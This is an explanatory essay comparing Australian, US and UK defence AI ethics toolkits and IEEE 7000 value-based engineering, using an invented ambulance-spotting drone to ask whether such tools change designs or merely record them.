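# Do Ethics Toolkits Change the Design of Autonomous Systems or Only Document It?

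## What is an ethics toolkit, and what counts as changing a design?

An ethics toolkit is a structured set of questions, forms or steps that a project team follows to find and address a system's ethical risks. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) describe toolkits in general as "curated collections of tools and materials". Like a first aid kit, an ethics toolkit contains what someone guessed in advance the user would need. The 27 AI ethics toolkits in their study ranged from software code to instructions for group activities.

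Many of the toolkits that defence ministries use deal with autonomous systems, a term with no settled meaning. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive for all British defence projects that include AI, provides a workable definition. An autonomous system takes a high-level goal from a person, perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, though a human may still be watching. An automated system performs only pre-programmed actions. A drone that flies a stored list of waypoints is automated, while a drone that is told to search a valley and works out its own route is autonomous. An operator may be able to predict the second drone's overall activity but not its next turn.

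States have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US military's definition rests mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. That definition may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The toolkits apply to much more than weapons. The British directive, for example, also covers logistics planning and language models in human resources software.

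### From principles to tools

An ethical principle is a short, general statement of a standard that a system, or the people responsible for it, must meet. The UK Ministry of Defence has five: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Organisations published many such lists from about 2018. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 80 public AI ethics guides by mid-2019. Defence principles from the UK, the US, Australia and NATO followed.

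A principle alone doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The British reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", but an engineer still has to find out what the system must do reliably, in which weather, and how many failures in a thousand are too many. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 AI practitioners and found the widest gap between supply and demand among the more practical aids. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The figures for codes of conduct were about 20% and 24%. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, but they fit interviewees' complaint that they had too many frameworks and too little clarity.

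Most ethics toolkits that matter for autonomous systems are one of three types. A checklist is a fixed list of questions a team must answer or actions it must complete, often at a set stage of the project. An ethical risk register is a running table that lists each risk with its rating, treatment, owner and date. A values-to-requirements method turns what stakeholders value into testable engineering requirements.

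A fourth tool is the impact assessment, a questionnaire or report on a system's likely effects on people. An organisation completes it before using the system, sometimes because law or policy requires it. Its questions can look just like a checklist's. The main difference is that the answers usually go to an approving official, a regulator or the public, as well as to the team working on the system.

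### The chain from principle to test

Several people in turn have to act on a principle before it changes a machine. A hypothetical example is a surveillance drone that labels the vehicles it detects and reports them to an operator.

A toolkit turns a principle, in this case reliability, into a question. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide for British defence teams, includes the question of how the system might fail and what the likely consequences would be. Someone on the team might answer that in heavy dust the drone could label an ambulance as a military truck. Once the team writes that answer down with a rating, it is a recorded risk. The risk becomes a requirement when the team adds a line to the specification such as "in dust of this density, the system shall mislabel no more than one ambulance in a thousand". The team must then make a design decision to meet the requirement, perhaps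 to add a second sensor or to use new training images from dusty places. Finally, the team tests the design by flying the drone through dust and counting the mistakes.

Engineers already use a chain like this for physical hazards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) requires programmes to keep a closed-loop hazard tracking system. For every hazard, the record must include the first risk rating and the target rating, the mitigations (actions meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful) that the team considered and the ones it chose, evidence that the risk fell, and formal acceptance of any remaining risk. The loop closes only when someone has verified the result. An ethical risk register with no column for verification follows only the early steps of this method.

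The weakest step is turning a value into a requirement. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that defence organisations went straight from principles to guidance without first drawing ethical requirements from the principles. The guidance then leaves the hard judgements to local teams, who may have no training in ethics. These teams also have little research to draw on, as a systematic review cited in *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) found only two studies on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements. Part of the difficulty is logical. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) sets out a hierarchy from values to norms to design requirements, in which the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones, so two competent teams could start from the same value and specify different drones.

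Traceability is the ability to follow a design feature back to the risk, value or decision that led to it. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it and back again. Machine learning makes this harder. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that traceability is often lost at the level of detailed software requirements, because no single line of code makes the drone recognise an ambulance. The ministry asks teams to show instead that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the higher requirement. In a system that learns, the relevant design decision may therefore be a change to a dataset.

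A toolkit can supply only the early links, which are the question and a place to write the answer. The later links need money, time and someone with the authority to delay a release. Wong and colleagues found that few of the toolkits in their sample gave any guidance on handling power inside an organisation.

### Four levels of effect

A claim that a toolkit "worked" can therefore mean several things, depending on how far the finding travelled. Four levels separate them.

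| Level of effect | What happened to the finding | Example from the invented drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team recorded it | The register has an entry that dust may lead the drone to mislabel ambulances. |
| 2 | The team assigned it as a task or requirement | The specification gains a limit on mislabelled ambulances, and a named engineer has to meet it by June. |
| 3 | The team built it into the design, or someone used it to stop or narrow the project | The engineer retrains the model on dusty footage, or the programme drops vehicle labelling altogether. |
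| 4 | Testers or users confirmed the result | In test flights through dust, the drone stays within the limit. |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is easy to overlook, because a team can implement a mitigation that doesn't work. Suppose the drone's software withholds a label whenever the model's confidence is low, but the model mislabels dusty ambulances with high confidence. The software would still show those wrong labels. The Department of Defense therefore requires checks that the team implemented the mitigation and that it is effective.

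Stopping a project counts as a design change, even though it leaves no design, because whether to build something, and for what use, is the first design decision a team makes. *Manage*, part of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes deciding whether development or deployment should proceed at all, and presents the weighing behind that decision as standard risk management. Many organisations attach the decision to a gate, a point that a project may not pass until it meets stated conditions. The US defence toolkit on Tradewind AI has a gate before the stage at which teams define requirements. Excluding cancellations would also rank a review that ended a bad weapons programme below one that moved a warning label.

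Cancellations will probably be rare, and their rarity alone should not count against a toolkit. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to halt development or deployment when the ethical risks are unacceptable. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but considers it much more likely that a team could modify a concept until it complied. If that is right, most of a toolkit's effect should be found in systems that were changed or narrowed.

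Software that prevents a drone from flying over a town narrows the system, but a handbook rule against flying there leaves the machine unchanged. The Department of Defense ranks mitigations by effectiveness, with design choices that remove the hazard at the top, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the most severe hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone. Training and warnings cannot justify rating a hazard "eliminated". A handbook rule that nobody enforces is closer to level 2 than to level 3.

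### Would the team have made the change anyway?

Reaching level 3 or 4 does not show that the toolkit caused the design change. Suppose the drone team retrained its model on dusty footage and recorded this in the register. The ethics workshop may have raised the problem. But the register would look the same if the drone had already failed an accuracy trial in the desert, the engineers were going to fix it anyway, and someone entered the fix afterwards to fill an empty row.

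The counterfactual test is whether the team would have made the change without the toolkit. A form cannot show this, because it describes only what happened with the toolkit.

The test is especially demanding in defence, where safety engineers usually scrutinise a design even without an ethics toolkit. US programmes must assess hazards from autonomy and AI within the system safety process, according to AcqNotes' reference page *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Mislabelling an ambulance is an ethical risk, but a competent safety engineer might well have listed it as a hazard anyway. More convincing evidence for an ethics toolkit would be findings that the existing processes were unlikely to catch, such as unfair treatment of a group or a decision for which no one is clearly responsible.

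Researchers in education and medicine handle the same problem by making comparisons, and Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, recommend learning from them. Ideally, researchers randomly assign similar teams to work with or without the tool and then compare what the teams produce. Where random assignment is impossible, statistical methods can approximate it. Both approaches are difficult with weapons programmes, which are few, secret and unlike one another. Dated design records are the next best source of evidence. If the specification had no limit on mislabelled ambulances before the workshop but has one afterwards, and a note links the change to the workshop, other explanations become less likely. They remain possible, because the bad news from the desert could have arrived in the same week.

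Forms can also fail to record a design change that a toolkit caused. An engineer who once worked through a checklist may design the next system differently because of it and never write down why.

Berman and colleagues distinguish a tool's usability, meaning how easily people can work with it, from its effectiveness, meaning whether using it causes the intended change. Most of the 37 publications they reviewed dealt with usability. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) reports uniformly high ratings from 30 design professionals, who scored the parts of a new toolkit on seven-point scales for clarity, usefulness and comprehensiveness. The researchers attribute the high scores partly to having chosen experienced designers who already worked with AI, and they state that the comparison did not assess effectiveness against a baseline.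 High ratings like these don't show that a toolkit changes a design, because a designer can sincerely find it clear and useful and still ship the same product.

### What the record is good for

"Only documentation" is a fair complaint against a toolkit promoted as a way to build better machines, but level 1 still has value because records are useful even when the design doesn't change.

One use of documentation is accountability, because without a record a minister can't find out who accepted a risk. The UK Ministry of Defence requires senior leaders to review AI ethical risks and keep evidence of how they decided to manage them, so that ministers, and through them Parliament, have some assurance about what the armed forces are using. The boards of the main defence organisations must also send a top official an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor can check.

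Lawyers need the material too. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Under the Australian defence method, contractors on riskier AI projects write a legal and ethical assurance plan, and Blanchard and colleagues note that it can inform those reviews. The team's own list of ways a weapon might go wrong helps a reviewer judge how it will behave around civilians.

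Extensive records can make a system look safer than it is, and readers outside the project have few ways to tell. Berman and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms co-opted impact assessments to further their own interests.

The file may matter most years later. The Department of Defense keeps the documents behind each formal risk acceptance for the life of the system, and its programme offices must give investigators of serious mishaps analyses of the hazards that contributed. If the hypothetical drone ever reports an ambulance as a military truck, investigators can look up whether anyone had considered dust, what the team decided to do about it, and who signed off.

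## How do defence checklists and ethical risk registers work?

Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom each have a written process for handling the ethical risks of military AI. In all three, a team records much the same information: what the system is for, who it could hurt, what the team will do about it, and who is responsible for the result. The processes differ in how a team scores a risk and in what happens if the team leaves the form blank.

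### Australia: a checklist, a risk matrix and a contractor's plan

The Australian method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report that 104 people from 45 organisations attended, including military officers, weapons manufacturers, academics and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Participants posted claims about the ethics of military AI on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. Only 56 people used the platform. The organisers kept the claims with enough evidence, support and contributors, consulted defence officials, and sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings, called facets.

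| Facet | What the team asks | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Human factors; transparency; scope; confidence; effectiveness; resilience; integration |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; supply chain; sovereign capability; data subjects; authority pathway |
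| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record do its actions leave? | Accountability; explainability |

The facets are subjects to ask about and don't set a standard to meet. Devitt and colleagues chose this form because participants had noticed that published ethical principles could contradict one another. The drawback is that a team can discuss all 20 topics and still not know whether it has done enough. The law facet is the most distinctly military of the five, and they found no equivalent for it in the Australian government's general AI principles or in the US defence principles.

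A project team then works through a checklist with six items:

- A. Describe the military context in which the AI will operate.
- B. Explain the types of decisions it will support.
- C. Explain how it will work with human operators, and what will protect it against misuse.
- D. Explain which ethical or other frameworks the project will use.
- E. Employ subject matter experts, for example in military ethics, law or human factors.
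- F. Employ suitable verification and validation techniques to reduce risk.

A team can complete items A to D by writing a few paragraphs. Only E and F require anything besides writing, and neither sets a minimum amount of work, so one afternoon with a lawyer would arguably satisfy E.

The ethical risk register, which the Australians call a risk matrix, has eight columns: activity, ethical issue, risk, actions, timeline, outcome, assignee and status. Devitt and colleagues give a sample row for unjust bias in an algorithm. The risk is "High", the action is to evaluate and reduce the bias, the timeline is the first two quarters, the assignee is "Stakeholder #1", and the work is "50% complete".

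The risk column in this matrix is for the risk to the project's objectives if the team ignores the issue, and the sample outcome is a lower risk to the project through, for example, more support from stakeholders. Harm to people outside the project counts only to the extent that it also threatens the project. The matrix also has no column for the risk that remains after treatment, so a manager who reads "50% complete" learns how much of the work is finished, but not whether the bias has decreased. The assignee and timeline columns do take a finding as far as level 2, an assigned task.

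For larger programmes, Devitt and colleagues propose a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), which the contractor writes when the ethical risk is "above a certain threshold". They don't define the threshold, and the matrix's sample rating is a word, so it gives no number to compare with one.

The LEAPP is nevertheless the part of the Australian method closest to engineering. Contractors would have to describe how legal and ethical assurance enters the analysis that sets the system's functional requirements. They would name their legal and ethical experts, explain how they will supervise subcontractors, and answer the five facet questions. They would also identify the design milestones at which they will run legal and ethical tests, and include a table showing where the plan covers each required item. Unlike the matrix, such a plan would give a customer a reason to ask for the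 test result at each milestone.

### The United States: six steps and a risk score

The American toolkit grew out of guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. The unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* describes how the guidelines take vendors and officials through planning, development and deployment. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the larger Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). The toolkit combines a long set of questions with a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source, that help a team act on the answers.

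The questions form an assessment called SHIELD, after its six steps. The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes them roughly as follows:

1. Set Foundations: the team identifies the laws, policies and ethical frameworks that apply, along with possible harms and opportunities.
2. Hone Operationalizations: the team decides how to measure whether it is meeting those foundations.
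3. Improve & Innovate: the team applies mitigations.
4. Evaluate Progress: the team measures how far the mitigations have worked.
5. Log for Traceability: the team checks its documentation and passes on lessons to other projects.
6. Detect via Continuous Monitoring: the team watches the system for declining performance.

The steps span a seven-stage life cycle, from intake, where a team describes the problem, to use in the field. The questions become more technical as the project advances. At intake, the team must identify the senior person accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. By the testing stage, the questions cover adversarial attacks, data drift and, for swarms, whether anyone has tested the devices together.

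Statements of concern connect the stages. Each describes a risk or opportunity in one or two sentences, and the team tracks it for the life of the project. The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks teams to give each one an estimated impact and likelihood, a way to track its priority, and options for mitigation. The department's *Examples of Statements of Concern* includes one about the accidental disclosure of sensitive data about individuals or groups. It proposes using software to monitor the risk of re-identification, and its mitigations include anonymising the data and encrypting it in transit. An engineer could start work on these measures the same day, as they are much more specific than "evaluate bias and conduct de-biasing".

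Before development begins, the team must assess whether AI suits the task at all and whether every statement of concern and mitigation has a benchmark for success and failure. On paper, if the ethical concerns are not sufficiently addressed, the US Department of Defense sends the team back to repeat intake and ideation, the stage at which it wrote the project's requirements.

Some questions carry the label [GATE]. The department says a team should address all of these before moving to the next stage, but projects may have to define for themselves what counts as passing, including the performance measure and the threshold. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) describes gates as "recommended considerations" for progression. Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect, so this is probably how its designers meant the label. The web application keeps no copy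 of a team's answers, which exist only in a file the team downloads, so an official would have to ask the project whether it had skipped its gates.

The scores come from a companion guide, the US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. A team sorts its risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. Legal, ethical and reputational factors fall under "operational". For each risk, the team chooses one of four likelihoods (very unlikely, up to about 20%; unlikely, 21–50%; likely, 51–80%; very likely, above 80%) and one of four consequences (minor, modest, major or extreme). It then reads the score off a grid. The team must write its own definition of "extreme" before it starts.

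Next the team chooses whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, then scores it again. The new score is the residual risk. DAGR also has a rule for systems that depend on each other. If one system has a 30% influence over another, the team adds 30% of the first system's residual score in each category to the second system's total, so a residual social score of 7 would add 2.1 points.

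The decimal suggests more precision than the method has. A likely, extreme risk scores 12 and a very unlikely, extreme one scores 4, so the grid appears to multiply a likelihood rank from 1 to 4 by a consequence rank from 1 to 4. If the other cells follow the same pattern, an unlikely event with modest consequences also scores 4. A catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance and a nuisance with a one-in-three chance would then add the same amount to the category total.

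A differently worded version of the ideation stage in the US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* refers teams to the military's general Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, instead of DAGR, as the scoring method for these questions. It also includes a question about how the project will obtain its authority to operate, the formal approval to run a system. The heading "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens" has become "Design to Reduce Risk" in this version.

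### One register entry, worked through

Suppose the surveillance drone, an uncrewed aircraft that labels vehicles, now reports to an operator who can order an attack. The laws of war protect ambulances, which may carry a red cross or red crescent on the roof. Devitt and colleagues mention attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen in which the attackers failed to recognise the hospitals' location and protected status. Participants at their workshop hoped that AI could reduce such mistakes. The team worries that the drone's classifier will miss the symbol.

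The invented entry below takes most of its columns from the Australian matrix and its scores from DAGR.

| Field | Entry, 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Activity | Training the vehicle classifier |
| Ethical issue | Law: protected symbols |
| Description | From operating altitude, a medical symbol on a roof may cover too few pixels for the classifier to detect. The aircraft may report an ambulance as a military truck, and an operator may order an attack on it. |
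| Likelihood | Likely (51–80%) to make at least one such report in a year |
| Consequence | Extreme: deaths of patients and medical staff |
| Score | 12 |
| Treatment | Retrain on aerial images of marked vehicles; withhold the "military" label when the image is too coarse to show a roof marking |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the classifier |
| Due date | 30 June 2027 |
| Likelihood after treatment | Very unlikely (0–20%) |
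| Consequence after treatment | Extreme |
| Score after treatment | 4 |
| Status | Not started |

The risk score fell from 12 to 4 on 11 January, but the classifier would still miss as many ambulances as before. The retraining is due at the end of June, and nobody has collected any images for it yet.

DAGR allows a team to lower a risk score just by selecting a mitigation strategy. In its own example, a team selects a strategy for a social risk, the likelihood moves from likely to very unlikely, and the score drops from 12 to 4. Under the American life-cycle questions, teams give the residual risk at ideation, the second of seven stages and two stages before development. Teams are supposed to update their risk assessments "as needed" after testing, so a careful team would correct an optimistic forecast, but managers would already have been reading it for months.

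Suppose the aircraft sees 50 marked ambulances in a year and misclassifies 2% of them as military. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, which is "likely". To bring the annual chance down to 20%, the team has to cut the error rate by more than three quarters, to about 0.45% per ambulance. To be 95% confident of having done so, it would need around 670 independent test views of marked ambulances without a single error. Real errors tend to cluster in bad light or bad weather, so even that figure is optimistic. Someone changed the register entry from "likely" to "very unlikely" without having to do any of these calculations or tests.

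The project's decision-makers choose the thresholds that determine whether a score of 4 is good enough. Under DAGR's sample rule, every risk must score below 6, each category must total less than 30, and the risk of harm to people or the environment must be zero. The ambulance entry meets the first condition but fails the last, as would almost anything that helps to select targets. A project that kept only the numerical limits could accept the entry in January.

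The register would need another row, because an aircraft that reliably spares vehicles with a red cross gives an enemy a reason to paint one on a missile truck. Devitt and colleagues point out that armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan have used ambulances as vehicle bombs, and that faking a protected symbol to fool an AI would be perfidy, an unlawful abuse of the symbol's protection. The treatment for the missed symbol has created this new risk, but a register with separately scored rows won't show that connection unless someone thinks to add it.

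A simple fix is to record two residual risk scores, one that the team forecasts and one that it enters only after a test. The American system safety standard already applies this principle by requiring verification before a hazard is closed. None of the published ethical risk templates discussed here has a column for the post-test score.

### The United Kingdom: the score decides who approves

In Britain the residual score also determines how senior the person approving the project must be. The British directive on AI in defence, JSP 936, is mandatory policy that uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The Ministry of Defence applies it to staff in every phase of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It does not cover common office software and public search engines where the risk is low.

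A team must assess a project's AI ethical risk at the outset, and again whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. For example, the team would have to reassess the ambulance-spotting aircraft if it moved from surveillance to targeting. The directive leaves the detailed method to the guidance in its second part. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*, government scientists designed an assessment toolkit that starts with a quick triage and uses impact and likelihood to decide who needs to own the risk. *The UK's AI Principles* includes further questions about possible misuse and the likely impact of *not* using the system, before the team identifies its stakeholders.

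The assessment has to address the ministry's five principles. For the aircraft, the requirements would work out something like this:

- Human-centricity: the team identifies everyone the aircraft could affect, including patients and ambulance crews, and assesses the effect on each group.
- Responsibility: the team states where humans exercise control, and who is accountable in each context of use.
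- Understanding: the team works out what operators need to know, such as the altitude above which the classifier can't see a roof marking.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the team analyses its data for unwanted bias. A training set full of red crosses with hardly any red crescents would put ambulances in many Muslim countries at greater risk.
- Reliability: the team defines a performance target and demonstrates it with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

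Reliability is the most demanding of these principles for engineers, because they have to set a target and then show that they have met it. The others leave more room for judgement, and the ministry accepts that what counts as good will differ for each use. Teams will almost always have to balance the principles against each other.

The overall rating then determines how far up the hierarchy a risk goes. Organisations such as the Royal Navy can deal with minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks need oversight at the level of the whole ministry, for instance from its investment approvals committee. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers, so even a cheap project can reach a minister because of its ethical risk alone.

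The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, which it defines as how serious a risk is if its controls are "in place and working as intended". The better reading seems to be that only existing controls count, so the aircraft in the January entry still needs high-level approval. The ministry supports this reading when it says that approval should not depend on "target" risk levels, a term risk managers commonly use for the level they hope to reach through further action. But a team could also read the definition as allowing it to assume that its planned retraining will work, rate the risk as moderate and skip senior approval. The directive would be safer if it explicitly ruled this out, since the team that rates the risk also wants the approval.

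Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper ethical assurance. Every project must identify this officer, and medium- and high-risk projects must notify the officer that they exist. Large or ethically risky projects are also advised, but not required, to have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. Suppliers do not have to appoint an equivalent officer, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a later ministry handbook.

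### What each tool obliges a team to do

| | Australian method | US toolkit | UK directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Nobody. A LEAPP would bind a contractor only through a contract. | Nobody. It is open to any defence AI project. | All ministry staff working with AI that is within its scope. |
| When | During project planning and development; a LEAPP would set test milestones. | Ideally from intake through to use, but a team can start at any stage. | At the outset, and after material changes. |
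| Can an unanswered item stop the project? | No rule for this. | No. A blank [GATE] item is a recommendation to wait. | Not automatically. A project needs approval at the right level, and unacceptable risk must halt it. |

Devitt and colleagues state that their report came out of a workshop and is not an official position of the Australian defence department. The LEAPP template is an example that nobody had approved for official use. If the department wrote the plan into a contract, it would probably have more force than anything else in the Australian method, because a customer can enforce the contract when a deliverable is missing.

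The department describes the US toolkit as having no legal or policy authority. DAGR's questions are likewise "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria", and if a project exceeds its risk threshold, the guide advises escalating the decision to field it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, creates some indirect pressure to use the toolkit. It requires projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the department's AI ethical principles, and the toolkit is one way to produce that evidence. A weapons team could therefore have a strong practical reason to fill in a voluntary form. The presidential order of June 2026 to update the directive may change this.

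JSP 936 has the most force of the three, but its requirement to stop work still depends on someone's judgement. Teams must halt when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risk is present. They may resume once they can manage the risk sufficiently, and leaving a box blank does not itself trigger a halt. If a project can't comply with a requirement, the ministry lets it tailor the directive, provided the team assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development when the ministry issued it. Organisations that can't yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how to meet them.

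## How do values-to-requirements methods work, and what do they add?

A values-to-requirements method turns what people care about into requirements in the specification that a tester can check, whereas an ethical risk register lists what could go wrong and scores it. Defence guidance gives little detail on how to get from values to requirements. The British directive, for example, leaves each team to work out which performance target would protect an ambulance crew.

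IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), sets out those steps. According to WU Vienna's *Value-based Engineering with ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000*, more than 150 experts took part in over 100 international calls to produce it between 2016 and 2021. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at WU Vienna, was vice-chair of that work and uses the name "value-based engineering" for the approach built on the standard. Her institute also ran the main experiments and several case studies on the approach, which is a reason to read the good results with some care.

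### The older root: value sensitive design

Value-based engineering grew out of value sensitive design, a design approach that researchers developed in the 1990s. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, describe the three kinds of investigation in value sensitive design. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology will affect and in what setting. In an empirical investigation, it finds out what those people need and value. In a technical investigation, it looks at how the technology could support or violate those values. Teams go back and forth between the three, so designers might revisit their list of stakeholders after interviewing an ambulance driver.

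Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, credit value sensitive design with more than 200 case studies but criticize it for never producing a process that companies could follow consistently. This gap is widest at the engineering stage. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, found that practitioners of value sensitive design have to borrow methods from ordinary software engineering to write requirements, and that it offers no method for tracing a requirement back to a value. Winkler also notes that nobody has built the same software in parallel with different methods and compared the results. Separate case studies can't replace such a comparison, which would come close to answering the counterfactual question.

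The field does have a useful way to think about the translation, as a hierarchy from values through norms to design requirements. Winkler discusses a version based on the work of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. A norm here is a rule about what people should do, or prevent, for the sake of the value. The hierarchy can also be read upwards, because each level gives the reason for the one below. An engineer who wonders why the drone has such an expensive lens should be able to trace it back to the protection of wounded people.

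### From a site visit to a specification

A team that follows IEEE 7000 first writes a concept of operations, a rough description of the system, its data flows, its setting and the people it affects. Spiekermann and Winkler want the team to explore that setting before reading any list of approved principles, because they think lists narrow what people notice. Their evidence is a student exercise about a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Other students, who skipped the list, went to the shop and talked to elderly customers, decided that helpfulness mattered most. Because the second group both skipped the list and visited the shop, the exercise can't show that the list caused the difference, but it does suggest that the visit was worthwhile.

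Next, the team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives answer three questions, each from a different tradition of moral philosophy. For the surveillance drone, the answers might look like this:

- Utilitarianism: which values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale? The safety of patients and ambulance crews, and also of the soldiers who rely on the drone.
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to people's character in the long run? Operators might lose the habit of looking for medical symbols themselves.
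- Duty ethics: which of the team's own maxims does the system affect that its members want society to keep? One engineer may believe that a person must always decide whom to attack.

Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it. The resulting lists are long. Across three case studies, each stakeholder came up with 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote.

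Some people affected by a system, such as a wounded enemy soldier, won't be at the workshop where its values are discussed. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) recommends actively involving outside stakeholders, including critics of the system and people who can speak for minorities. But Winkler found that neither IEEE 7000 nor value sensitive design gives teams a sensible way to limit the number of stakeholders, so someone has to choose whose values count. Much of the influence falls to the "value lead", a role in IEEE 7000 that involves helping to identify, rank and document values and also building compromises between stakeholders. Winkler, who was a member of the standard's working group, calls this combination of tasks "too powerful and therefore dangerous".

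The philosophical reply is that values don't depend on who attends the workshop. The method draws on material value ethics, which treats values as real whatever anyone thinks of them. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that a chief executive may consider privacy outdated but cannot change the fact that the value exists. This helps an absent person only if somebody in the room thinks of the value in question. The law protects the wounded soldier better, since the Geneva Conventions apply whether or not anyone in the workshop thinks of him.

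A programmer can't do much with 117 values, so the team groups them. Each group has a core value, such as privacy, and several value qualities that make it concrete, such as informed consent. The team fills gaps using the law and the philosophical literature. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups by importance to the organisation. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their personal maxims.

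Teams using Spiekermann and Winkler's method are not supposed to trade core values off against each other. In one example, a fashion shop's elderly customers might put helpfulness above privacy, but Spiekermann and Winkler expect legal and political commitments to move privacy back up the ranking. Practitioners of value sensitive design expect values to conflict and negotiate over them when they do. One technique is to look for "value dams", features that at least a few stakeholders would strongly reject. Winkler thinks it remains to be seen in practice whether a team can build a successful system without this kind of negotiation.

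For each pair of core value and value quality, the team writes an ethical value requirement, which can be technical or organisational. For example, the fashion shop's app might need a large help button, and the shop would also have to hire enough staff to answer the calls. Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to qualify each requirement with precise adjectives or, better, with thresholds that a tester can use later.

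The method then turns into risk management. The team lists what could prevent it from meeting each requirement, calls these threats, and writes a system requirement, or control, to counter each one. For high-risk systems, it also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat and documents the residual risk. This resembles the defence registers, but each risk is now tied to a specific requirement, ideally one with a threshold, which makes it harder to lower the risk score by simply entering a new number.

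The team records the whole chain in a value register, with numbered links from each value to its controls. Ordinary projects can lack the written requirements needed for such a chain. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine learning system for 15 months and found that its requirements existed but nobody had written them down, so an auditor would have nothing to trace.

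### From the wounded to a 1% miss rate

The register entry for the drone's classifier contained a forecast that retraining would cut the risk score from 12 to 4. A values-to-requirements method would lead to something like this invented chain instead:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Protecting the wounded |
| Norm | Forces must not attack a marked medical vehicle unless it has lost its legal protection. |
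| Ethical value requirement | The aircraft shall warn the operator about any vehicle with a visible medical symbol before the operator can select it as a target. |
| Threat | From operating altitude, the symbol covers too few pixels. |
| System requirement | When a symbol covers at least 20 by 20 pixels, the classifier shall miss it less than 1% of the time. |
| Design decision | Fit a longer lens; retrain on images of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. |
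| Test | 299 independent images of marked vehicles, with no misses |

To find the number of images needed, suppose the classifier's true miss rate is exactly 1%, just too high to pass. The chance that it has no misses on n independent images is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team wants that chance to be at most 5%. Solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the team needs 299 images. To allow for one miss, it has to plan for 473.

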